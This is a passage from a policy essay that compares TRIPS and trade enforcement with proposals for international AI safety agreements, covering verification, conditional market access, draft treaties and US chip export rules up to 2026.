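Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for combinations of methods that cover each other's weak points. If three independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. That is well above the roughly 46 per cent that made compliance worthwhile in the earlier example of trade linkage. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a small site with a few trusted staff could escape satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers at the same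 time.

### When less computing is enough

The better training methods that weaken compute thresholds also make secret projects harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Satellites would stop reliably detecting the data centre well before on-chip meters were widespread.

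Governments also could not easily stop the research behind this progress. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to advance frontier AI would still need a bigger, more visible site for testing.

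Developers can also spread training across many locations. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most capable models. If it can, inspectors would have to find many small sites instead of one large one.

Tracking new chips and supervising declared ones would be less affected, because both work chip by chip. This is a good reason to start registries early, since chips recorded at the factory won't have to be found later.

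### Trade rules that protect source code

Intellectual property rules could also obstruct inspectors. AI companies protect much of their work as trade secrets, and some have cited these secrets to resist audits, according to *Digital disruption* (Jones, 2023). TRIPS requires only that a company can take legal action when someone reveals its secrets. Several newer trade agreements also forbid governments to demand source code, the instructions that programmers write. The United States introduced this rule in the Trans-Pacific Partnership negotiations to oppose disclosure requirements like those used in China, India and Nigeria.

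Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement prohibits a member from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, from another member's company as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still obtain the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The agreement also has a broad exception for national security.

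The clause would hinder AI inspection less than it might seem. It protects only foreign companies, so it would not stop the US government from inspecting OpenAI. It covers source code, but a model's abilities depend heavily on its weights, the numbers set during training. Testers can also learn a great deal just by questioning the model.

Canada would run into difficulty if it wanted to examine an American model before letting it onto the market. The exception would cover an investigation of one suspect model, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its training code for routine screening might not count as a "specific" inspection. It is also doubtful whether an international inspectorate would count as a regulator of one of the members.

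The digital economy agreement that the United Kingdom and Singapore signed in 2022 has a broader exception. Jones explains that it extends to conformity assessment bodies, which check products against standards before they go on sale, and that it gives authorities actual access to the code. The United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in WTO talks in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

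Members of an AI agreement could give its inspections priority over source-code clauses in their trade agreements with each other. The AI agreement could not take rights away from a country that did not join, so companies based there could still rely on any source-code clause in their government's trade agreements.

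## What the treaties changed, according to the studies

Researchers have asked separately whether intellectual property treaties changed laws, whether they changed what people did, and who gained. These questions need separate answers because a country can adopt a copyright law without enforcing it, or enforce it and still end up poorer. Researchers know most about the legal changes, because laws are public.

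### Patent laws after 1995

The standard measure of intellectual property protection is an index of patent rights that the economists Juan Carlos Ginarte and Walter Park published in 1997. No copyright index is as widely used. Ginarte and Park score each country from 0 to 5, with up to one point in each of five areas: the range of inventions it protects, the length of protection, the legal means of enforcement, membership in patent treaties, and the absence of rules that take away a patent owner's rights.

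Park's 2008 update covers 122 countries. Their average score rose from 2.58 in 1995, when TRIPS took effect, to 3.34 in 2005. Some large developing countries moved much further:

| Country | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.48 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| China | 2.12 | 3.09 | 4.08 |
| India | 1.23 | 2.27 | 3.76 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.88 |

India's timing fits TRIPS well, since its deadline for granting patents on medicines fell in 2005. China's fits less well, because about half of its increase came before 2000 and it joined the WTO only in December 2001. China was negotiating for membership before 2000, so TRIPS may have influenced its laws before binding it, but American threats of sanctions may have influenced them too.

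A country can raise its score on the index through some changes that require little of its government. TRIPS is one of the five treaties the index counts, so joining adds 0.2 points even if nothing else changes. The enforcement points depend mainly on which remedies the law offers, such as interim court orders, and much less on how quickly judges grant them.

### Why some countries went further than TRIPS

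Many developing countries adopted stricter rules than TRIPS required. Honduras protects copyright for 75 years instead of the required 50, and Cambodia made it a crime to distribute tools for breaking copy protection. Such rules are often called TRIPS-plus, especially when another trade agreement requires them. Adopting them is puzzling because these countries mostly import books, software and medicines, so stronger protection tends to raise what they pay.

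Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, tried to explain why developing countries adopt American-style intellectual property rules that go beyond TRIPS. The Ginarte–Park index was of little use for this because TRIPS had made many of the features it measures compulsory. They built a new index of the additional rules, from 0 to 9, and scored 121 developing countries for every year from 1995 to 2008. Their regressions compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of characteristics that stay the same, such as a legal system inherited from a colonial power.

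The table shows how much of the change within countries each factor accounted for on its own:

| Factor | Share explained by this factor alone |
|---|---|
| Trade agreement with the United States in force | 4.19% |
| Income per person, a rough proxy for voluntary imitation | 3.71% |
| Citizens studying in the United States | 3.27% |
| American training courses on intellectual property | 2.75% |
| Highest score among the country's neighbours | 2.54% |
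| US review of the country's tariff preferences | 0.43%, not statistically significant |
| Place on the US priority watch list | 0.33%, not statistically significant |

A trade agreement with the United States was associated with an increase of almost two points on the nine-point scale. This is partly expected, since the agreements require such rules. Morin and Gold found that most signatories changed their laws, although some scholars had suspected that governments signed the agreements without intending to make changes.

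Training and study abroad together explained more than trade agreements did. In 2008, the US government's intellectual property academy trained over 4,100 foreign officials. Such training may persuade officials that stricter rules suit their country. Governments also followed their neighbours, probably to attract foreign investors. That effect was strongest from 1998 to 2000, when many countries were rewriting their laws to meet the TRIPS deadline.

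Coercion mattered mainly at the start. Between 1995 and 1999, being on the priority watch list was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in a country's score the following year. From 2000 to 2008, the effect was no longer significant, and countries whose tariff preferences were under review scored about 0.6 points lower. Morin and Gold think that WTO rules had made unilateral threats less credible and that some governments gained support at home by resisting them. Washington may also have reviewed countries that were already resisting.

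The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The model explains 53 per cent of the variation, but the seven individual shares add up to only about 17 per cent. The rest of the explained variation is shared among factors that moved together, so the regression can't assign it to any one of them. The published tables also include no control for the calendar year. The count of training courses could only rise over the period, and the average index score also rose steadily, so part of the link between them may reflect a shared upward trend.

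The study may also attribute some effects of coercion to trade agreements. The United States had Jordan and the Dominican Republic on its priority list or under special review within the three years before they signed. If such pressure helped produce the agreements, the small figure for the watch list understates the effect of coercion.

The result on training officials is encouraging for AI because such training is cheap and hardly any government objects to it. A course on testing models for dangerous capabilities could spread a common method before a treaty required one. But American copyright training worked on officials whose countries could easily copy a foreign statute, whereas running a capability test takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the model.

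### How often American pressure succeeded

Success rates for Section 301 cases depend heavily on what counts as a success. Elliott and Bayard (1994) counted a case as a success if the United States at least partly achieved its negotiating aims. By that definition, 35 of the 72 cases that ended between 1975 and 1993 succeeded (49 per cent).

Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, extended the list to 87 cases and graded them more finely. Twelve ended with no agreement. Another 30 produced agreements that the other country never carried out or later reversed. The United States got part of what it wanted in 34 cases and nearly everything in 11. The success rate is 52 per cent counting partial successes and 13 per cent without them.

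Two intellectual property cases show how much the researchers' ratings depend on when they stop tracking a case. Taiwan settled a copyright dispute in June 1992 but took another 18 months to pass and properly enforce the necessary laws, so the researchers rated the case a partial success. Brazil promised new patent and copyright laws in February 1994 but missed both deadlines, so the researchers rated the case a failure. Brazil did pass the patent law in 1996 and the copyright law in 1998.

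Pressure worked better on countries that sold a lot to the United States. A country whose exports to the American market, as a share of its national income, were 7 percentage points above average was about 13 percentage points more likely to give way. The type of practice the United States objected to mattered even more. It succeeded in 20 of 27 cases about barriers at the border, such as import quotas, but in only 25 of 60 other cases. Weak copyright enforcement is not a border barrier, so it belongs with the other cases, although Elliott and Richardson found little difference in success between newer subjects such as intellectual property and traditional trade complaints.

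They also found no evidence that public threats helped, even when the United States published a list of goods it might tax. Actual retaliation has an even worse record, working less than 20 per cent of the time in an analysis that the Cato Institute cites. That figure does not prove that sanctions are useless. Benavente (2010) explains in *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* that a government that fears sanctions usually settles before they begin, so the governments that face them are mostly the stubborn ones.

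Taking a dispute to an international forum seems to have helped. Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist, compared 189 American trade actions from 1975 to 2000 and reported in Good Authority that the United States was 34 per cent less likely to win concessions when it acted alone, even though it could threaten harsher retaliation. Benavente likewise found that Section 301 disputes succeeded more often when they also went to the GATT or the WTO, mostly through early settlements and less often after a ruling. These are correlations, and American officials may have taken their strongest legal cases to the international forum.

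A negotiating success may not help the companies that complained. In 1987 the US government's auditor, GAO, asked companies that had petitioned for action how their complaints had turned out. Among those who said the other country had partly ended the unfair practice, half said their losses had stayed the same or grown. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods over China's pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. According to the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns against taxes, a US government review in 2024 concluded that China had taken largely superficial measures and kept many of the practices.

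### Piracy since TRIPS

Most figures on piracy come from industries that lobby against it. The longest series, on software, comes from the Business Software Alliance. It estimates that the unlicensed share of software in China fell from 92 per cent in 2003 to 66 per cent in 2017, while the worldwide share barely changed, from 36 to 37 per cent.

The worldwide rate understates the improvement within countries. In 2007, for example, the Alliance estimated that piracy fell in 67 of 108 countries and rose in only eight, yet the world average went up by three percentage points. Computer sales were growing fastest in countries with high piracy, so those countries counted for more in the average.

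The method is also sensitive to errors in estimating installed software. The Alliance estimated how much software a country's computers contained, subtracted legal sales, and counted the remainder as unlicensed. If it estimated 100 programs and 34 legal sales, the piracy rate would be 66 per cent. If the computers really held only 80 programs, the rate would be 57.5 per cent. Correcting the estimate would lower the reported rate by 8.5 points even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

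Even if the decline in China is real, TRIPS may not have caused it. Chinese incomes rose quickly, software companies began to check licences online, and in 2006 the Chinese government told computer makers to install licensed operating systems before sale. That order, issued under American pressure, applied to a small number of manufacturers instead of millions of users. An AI agreement could likewise place duties on the few companies that train frontier models or make advanced chips.

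China's music market changed even more. In July 2015 the government ordered streaming services to remove unlicensed songs, and they took down more than 2.2 million. By 2017 China was among the ten largest markets for recorded music, according to the industry's federation. China had been in the WTO for almost 14 years when it gave that order. By then it had large streaming companies that had paid for licences and wanted to stop rivals from offering the same songs free. American publishers had turned against reprinting for a similar reason in the 1880s.

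Research from outside the copyright industries links piracy to prices and incomes. *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies*, a 2011 Social Science Research Council study of Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Bolivia, found little evidence that enforcement had reduced the overall supply of pirated goods. Relative to local incomes, a film or a copy of Microsoft Office in Brazil, Russia or South Africa cost five to ten times as much as in the United States. A 2018 University of Amsterdam survey of nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries found more piracy where purchasing power was lower. Google, which had its own interest in the debate, paid for that survey.

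The evidence that TRIPS changed copyright law is much clearer than the evidence that it changed how much people copied. Its enforcement rules gave copyright owners tools, such as court orders and customs seizures, that some used effectively. But no study cleanly separates the effect of those tools from the effects of rising incomes and cheaper legal alternatives to pirated copies.

### Gains and losses

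The best-known estimates of who gained from TRIPS concern patents, and they can't simply be applied to copyright, because a reader who finds one novel too expensive can buy another, while a patient may have no substitute for a patented drug.

Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia studied Indian sales of fluoroquinolone antibiotics in 1999 and 2000, before India granted patents on medicines. They estimated how buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated what would happen if foreign patents forced the Indian versions off the market. In the simulation, India would lose about $305 million a year. Indian manufacturers would lose roughly $50 million of that in profits, and patients would bear nearly all the rest. Without price controls, foreign companies would gain about $20 million a year, roughly one-fifteenth of India's loss.

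Later evidence showed smaller effects than this forecast. Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal (2016) studied the Indian market after the country introduced medicine patents in 2005. Drugs that received a patent became only 3 to 6 per cent more expensive on average, and sales hardly changed. India's law included safeguards. Companies that already made a drug could often continue in return for a royalty, and patent officers could refuse minor variations on old drugs. The government kept its power to control prices and could issue compulsory licences, a right the Doha Declaration had confirmed. The forecast had assumed that Indian producers would have to leave the market, but often they did not.

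The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* for 2002 updated earlier work by the economist Phillip McCalman on transfers between countries. It estimated that if TRIPS were fully applied, American patent owners would receive about $19 billion a year more from abroad than Americans would pay to foreign owners. South Korea would pay about $15 billion more than it received, and China about $5 billion more. These figures were calculated from the estimated value of patents, not from records of payments, and they leave out any benefit from new inventions.

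Defenders of TRIPS argued that poorer countries would get new inventions in return for granting patents, since the patents would reward research into their diseases. Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan (2012) tested this with data on drug trials. Patents in rich countries were associated with more research, but new patent laws in developing countries did not lead to more work on the diseases most common there.

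Some of the cleanest evidence on copyright long predates TRIPS. Napoleon's victories brought French copyright law to Lombardy and Venetia in 1801, while other Italian states had none. Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser found that the two regions then produced more and better operas than the rest of Italy. Later extensions of the copyright term brought no comparable gain. Because battles decided which states got copyright, the result is unlikely to reflect those states' prior wish to support composers. The study offers little evidence about countries that import most of their music, and it is compatible with Khan's finding that the young United States benefited from piracy.

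A safety agreement would distribute its benefits differently from a patent treaty. Patent royalties go from users to owners, so one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Fewer AI accidents would help every country, including those that developed no models. But a few developers would have to pay for testing and delays, and customers would wait longer for new products.

### Evidence from treaties in other fields

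Steven Hoffman and colleagues ran a wider test in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the journal PNAS in 2022. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

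Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some of these treaties may work but have not been studied rigorously enough to prove it.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by few countries did better than those negotiated by many. Effects were larger around signing than after ratification.

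These findings are a bad sign for current AI diplomacy. The Paris Call relies on transparency and shared warnings and has no penalties. António Guterres wants a framework that includes all UN members, but agreements negotiated through UN agencies showed no measurable effects in the synthesis. On this evidence, a small agreement with penalties looks more promising.

The result for trade treaties does not mean that linking AI to trade would make safety rules work. Studies of trade treaties often measure whether trade grew. Lower tariffs usually benefit exporters in both countries, so each government has allies at home who want it to comply, while a safety rule has few such allies. Economists also disagreed for years about whether even the WTO increased trade, after Andrew Rose reported in 2004 that members did not clearly trade more than comparable non-members.

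Governments also choose where to accept penalties, so treaties with enforcement mechanisms may differ from other treaties in ways unrelated to enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries keep 80 per cent of their promises on easy subjects and 40 per cent on hard ones, with or without penalties. If eight of ten easy treaties have enforcement mechanisms but only two of ten hard ones do, compliance averages 72 per cent with enforcement and 48 per cent without, a difference due entirely to the choice of subjects.

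A simple comparison could also make enforcement look weaker than it is, because governments may insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting. The synthesis does not establish which bias is stronger.

The same problem affects the decision to join. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that countries do not join treaties at random, which complicates any estimate of a treaty's effect. They see joining as a burden that a government would generally take on only if it intended to comply. But they argue that treaties can still have an effect. A government may join because it intends to comply, and the treaty may then constrain a later government that finds compliance inconvenient.

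### Telling TRIPS apart from everything else

The ideal study of TRIPS would compare countries that had to obey it with similar countries that did not. Few countries of the second kind exist, because almost every significant economy joined the WTO. Those still outside it, such as North Korea and Eritrea, differ from members in too many ways to make a useful comparison.

The staggered deadlines help a little, because researchers can compare countries that had to comply by 1996 with those that had until 2000 or later, and see whether conduct changed when each deadline arrived. But the groups already differed. Developing countries got more time because they were poorer, and many were also opening their economies, receiving foreign investment and facing Special 301 reviews in the same years. A country that grew quickly would probably have strengthened its patent law anyway once it had its own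 inventions to protect.

The effect of bilateral pressure is even harder to separate from that of the treaties. South Korea changed its copyright law in 1986 under American pressure through Section 301, so a study that starts in 1995 records the law as already strong and finds little for TRIPS to change. But the same American campaign produced both the Korean law and much of TRIPS, and there may be no clear way to divide the credit between them.

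### Measuring safer development

An AI treaty would be even harder to evaluate, because so few countries have frontier developers. Morin and Gold compared 121 countries, but a study of frontier AI would have only the United States, China and perhaps a handful of others, which is too few for this kind of regression. Researchers would have to compare individual companies or models before and after the rules took effect.

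What developers did would be a better measure of an AI agreement's effects than the number of laws passed, though counting laws would be tempting, as it was with patents. A country could score full marks on an index of AI law by copying the EU's AI Act, without employing anyone who could test a model. Better measures would record how many models went through outside testing before release, how often a bad result delayed a release, and how long known flaws stayed unrepaired. Someone would have to collect these figures before the agreement began to make a comparison possible.

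A new reporting duty would probably raise the number of recorded incidents at first, even if developers were becoming safer, because companies would report events they had previously kept private.

Preventing a catastrophe is the outcome that matters most, but even ten years without one would be very weak evidence that an agreement had worked. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰) to about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰), so it would be likely with or without the agreement.

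## Making trade in AI conditional on common rules

TRIPS enforces copyright by threatening a country's trade in other goods. Several proposals would instead restrict trade in AI itself. Under conditional market access, countries would trade AI products, or the chips needed to make them, only with countries that meet agreed rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out the fullest early version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their group included two Microsoft employees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later co-led the World Internet Conference report that mentions TRIPS.

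The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country has written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator can enforce them. National regulators would license and inspect developers, partly for reasons of secrecy, since the US government would be unlikely to let an international staff study the training methods of American laboratories. A country without the means to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would impose any penalties itself. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

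The standards could begin with three licences. A company would need one licence to train large models and another for each model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

The IAIO would have no penalties of its own. Its members would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban a condition of certification and the export ban a possible second condition.

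Civil aviation already works in a similar way. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether foreign regulators meet the UN agency's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, so even those with good safety records had a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

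### Making members enforce the ban

Most agreements leave punishment to whichever members are willing to bear the losses. A government that stops trading with a violator loses business, while every other member benefits if the violator gives in. Each member would therefore prefer that another member act.

Under the stronger version of the proposal, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would violate the standards and could lose its own certificate. Suppose a member has $3 billion a year of AI trade with a country that has just lost its certificate, and $8 billion with the remaining members. Keeping the ban costs it $3 billion and ignoring the ban puts $8 billion at risk, so it keeps the ban without anyone having to organize a campaign. Trager and colleagues point out that members would then have to act collectively to avoid enforcement.

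The agreement could also unravel if the departure of a few large markets led others to leave. If members that account for $6 billion of the same country's trade leave too, it has $9 billion of trade outside the agreement and $2 billion inside it, and leaving becomes cheaper than staying.

Somebody must also still decide to withdraw a certificate, so the proposal would mostly shift the political fight to that decision. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The United States and China would then help judge their own certificates, unless the rules excluded them from those votes.

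Under TRIPS, a WTO member keeps its trading rights until it has lost a case and failed to comply, and even then only the winner may retaliate, within a limit. A country without an IAIO certificate, by contrast, would be shut out by every member at once, with no such limit, and would have to prove that it qualified for entry. The IAIO would also examine how well a country's regulator works, whereas TRIPS does not set how much governments must spend on enforcement.

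Trager and colleagues cite the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues to support linking AI rules to trade, but its favourable result concerned treaties about trade itself. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent. It requires members to ban trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. South Korea, whose electronics factories used the chemicals and sold their products to members, joined in 1992. Almost every country eventually joined, though many also wanted the money that the treaty offered poorer members from 1990.

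### Whether trade law would allow the bans

An appendix to the proposal argues that the bans are lawful on their face. WTO agreements on goods and services let a country restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. Those agreements' security exceptions offer a second defence. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

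A government that relied on the health exception would have to show that its ban was necessary. WTO tribunals weigh the importance of a measure's aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade, then ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI are serious enough to make the aim important. How much the ban contributes and what alternatives exist depend on its design, and they expect it to pass if it actually reduces the risk.

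The harder legal problem is that the ban could treat identical products differently. For example, it could block one of two identical cars because an uncertified country's AI helped design it. The appendix says only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how a product was made.

A dispute about shrimp gives some idea of the answer. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught by turtle-safe methods. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effect and to admit individual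 shipments of shrimp caught safely. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001.

By analogy, a trade ban that exempts only certified countries would be easier to defend if it also exempted careful developers in uncertified ones. That would weaken the scheme, because those developers would no longer need their governments to regulate anyone else. The legal risk is smaller than it once was, since a member that lost a case could block the ruling by appealing to a WTO body that no longer hears appeals. But smaller members might still hesitate to join a scheme of doubtful legality.

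### What became of the proposal

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the new regime and wanted its structure agreed within six months. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and issued a declaration about the risks of AI, but it didn't include a plan for such a regime. No group of governments has created one since. Parts of the idea exist separately. The EU's AI Act keeps non-compliant systems off the European market, and American export controls deny chips to some countries, but neither depends on an international certificate of safety.

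Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reuse the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which reviews the proposals made since 2023 and outlines a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would judge the results, and governments would have to pause any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models, which the IAIO leaves out.

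Scholefield and colleagues rate trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives, and note that an agreement like Trager's between the leading AI countries could attract many others. But their list of treaty provisions includes neither incentive. It makes governments responsible for enforcement without specifying any consequence for those that fail to enforce.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes much stricter rules. If Anyone Builds It published it alongside a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Only members could own or operate the factories that make AI chips, or dangerous quantities of the chips themselves. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia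 H100 chips would be supervised. MIRI presents the text as an illustration and admits that its thresholds are guesses.

The IAIO would deny chips to non-members to make joining attractive. MIRI's draft would deny them because an outsider with enough chips might build a superintelligence, which "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Its notes contrast this standard with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear powers low but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The draft would also require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against dangerous development in countries outside the treaty.

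Shlomit Wagman, who chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), recommends the FATF as a model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). The FATF is not based on a treaty. It publishes recommendations, sends assessors to examine each country's laws and practice, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive.

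For AI, Wagman proposes expert panels that would assess governments and companies by results, not by technical procedures that would soon be outdated. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. An understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but Wagman thinks lasting pressure needs a broader coalition such as the G20.

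| Design | What a violator or outsider loses | What a member gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chips | Members' markets and help with monitoring |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing specified | Trade and shared benefits favoured in the review, but not in the listed provisions |
| MIRI's draft | AI chips and the means to make them | Supervised use of AI chips |
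| Wagman | Rising costs, not yet specified | Market access and cooperation |

The FATF's record is mixed. Trager and colleagues report that countries' compliance with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Those figures mostly measure what countries' laws say, and Trager and colleagues concede that nobody can easily measure money laundering itself. The pressure also falls mainly on weaker countries. In 2025 the FATF's black list contained only Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without blacklisting it. An AI body that worked the same way would put pressure mainly on countries that have no frontier developers.

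### Rewards that members could lose

A country without a frontier developer has little to fear from a ban on exporting AI, but it may still want chips, access to models, or help in using them. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO or a sister organization share safe AI technology. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for joint international laboratories and for distributing AI resources among members. They add that leading countries might favour distributing resources because it could win customers for their companies.

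An offer works as an incentive only while a government can withdraw it. A country that receives a model's weights still has them after it breaks the rules. It also keeps any chips it has received, although these become obsolete and need replacing within several years. Access to a model over the internet, or to computing power in another member's data centre, can be cut off the same day. Negotiators who want leverage would therefore probably offer services more readily than hardware. The countries receiving the offer might prefer hardware because it is harder to take back.

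Promises of help also need more detail than those in TRIPS, which set no amounts. An AI agreement could specify how much computing time each member will receive if it passes its assessment.

### American chip rules since 2025

The United States has come closest to using chips in this way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips with few limits. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most of the rest, from Malaysia to Switzerland, each faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

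According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to give the most advanced models and large chip clusters to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. These measures dealt mainly with theft and resale, but the rule still offered a graded reward for meeting common conditions, and the United States alone judged whether destinations had met them.

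The rule never applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the audit office GAO. Kharon reported that the Trump administration dropped it 48 hours before that deadline and called its requirements burdensome. Chip companies and several American allies had also objected. Most of the rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026.

Policy towards China both tightened and loosened during that time. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen customers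 who used the chips remotely.

The rule of November 2026 tightened controls again by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives significant computing power to companies based in, or with a parent in, China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,840 units each. Chinese laboratories had been able to get round the ban on shipping chips to Shanghai by renting them in Kuala Lumpur, and BIS (2026) says the rule is designed to close this loophole.

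The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries. Johnson also describes reports that the company Megaspeed was involved in Nvidia chip deals worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

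None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns how safely the buyer develops AI. A Malaysian company would need a licence even if it were more careful than an American company in Malaysia that could qualify for the exclusion. These rules show that a government can attach conditions to chips and extend them to rented computing power. They provide much less evidence about whether other countries would accept safety rules in return.

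### Malaysia's trade agreement

Export controls have also entered trade agreements. According to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the agreement the two countries signed in October 2025 commits Malaysia to cooperate on export controls and investment security. It also commits Malaysia to join and fully implement important treaties on intellectual property, an older American concern.

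Article 5.2 goes beyond cooperation and calls on Malaysia to align with American export controls. Under Article 5.1, when Washington takes trade measures against a third country for economic or national security reasons, Malaysia shall adopt measures "with equivalent restrictive effect". Malaysian critics called this a surrender of the country's neutrality. The trade minister replied that Malaysia had only to discuss such matters and would act "if necessary", according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The first question in the trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) is whether the article forces Malaysia to follow American sanctions.

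Malaysia's response to the new chip rule suggests a limit to what such pressure can achieve. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the government told data centres to comply on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington released the rule and a day before it took effect. The industry has attracted almost $100 billion of investment since 2021. But on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets.

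Tariffs were under discussion throughout. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that in July the 10 per cent American tariff on Malaysian goods depended on reforms against forced labour, and that an investigation into overcapacity could raise it. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that talks will run into early 2027 and that Malaysia wants to keep the total tariff at or below 19 per cent. A government that must satisfy one partner on labour, factory capacity and chips at the same time cannot know which concession will lower the tariff, so it has less reason to make any particular one.

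Singapore sought a reward in the same week. It agreed with Washington to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

### Trade threats against regulation

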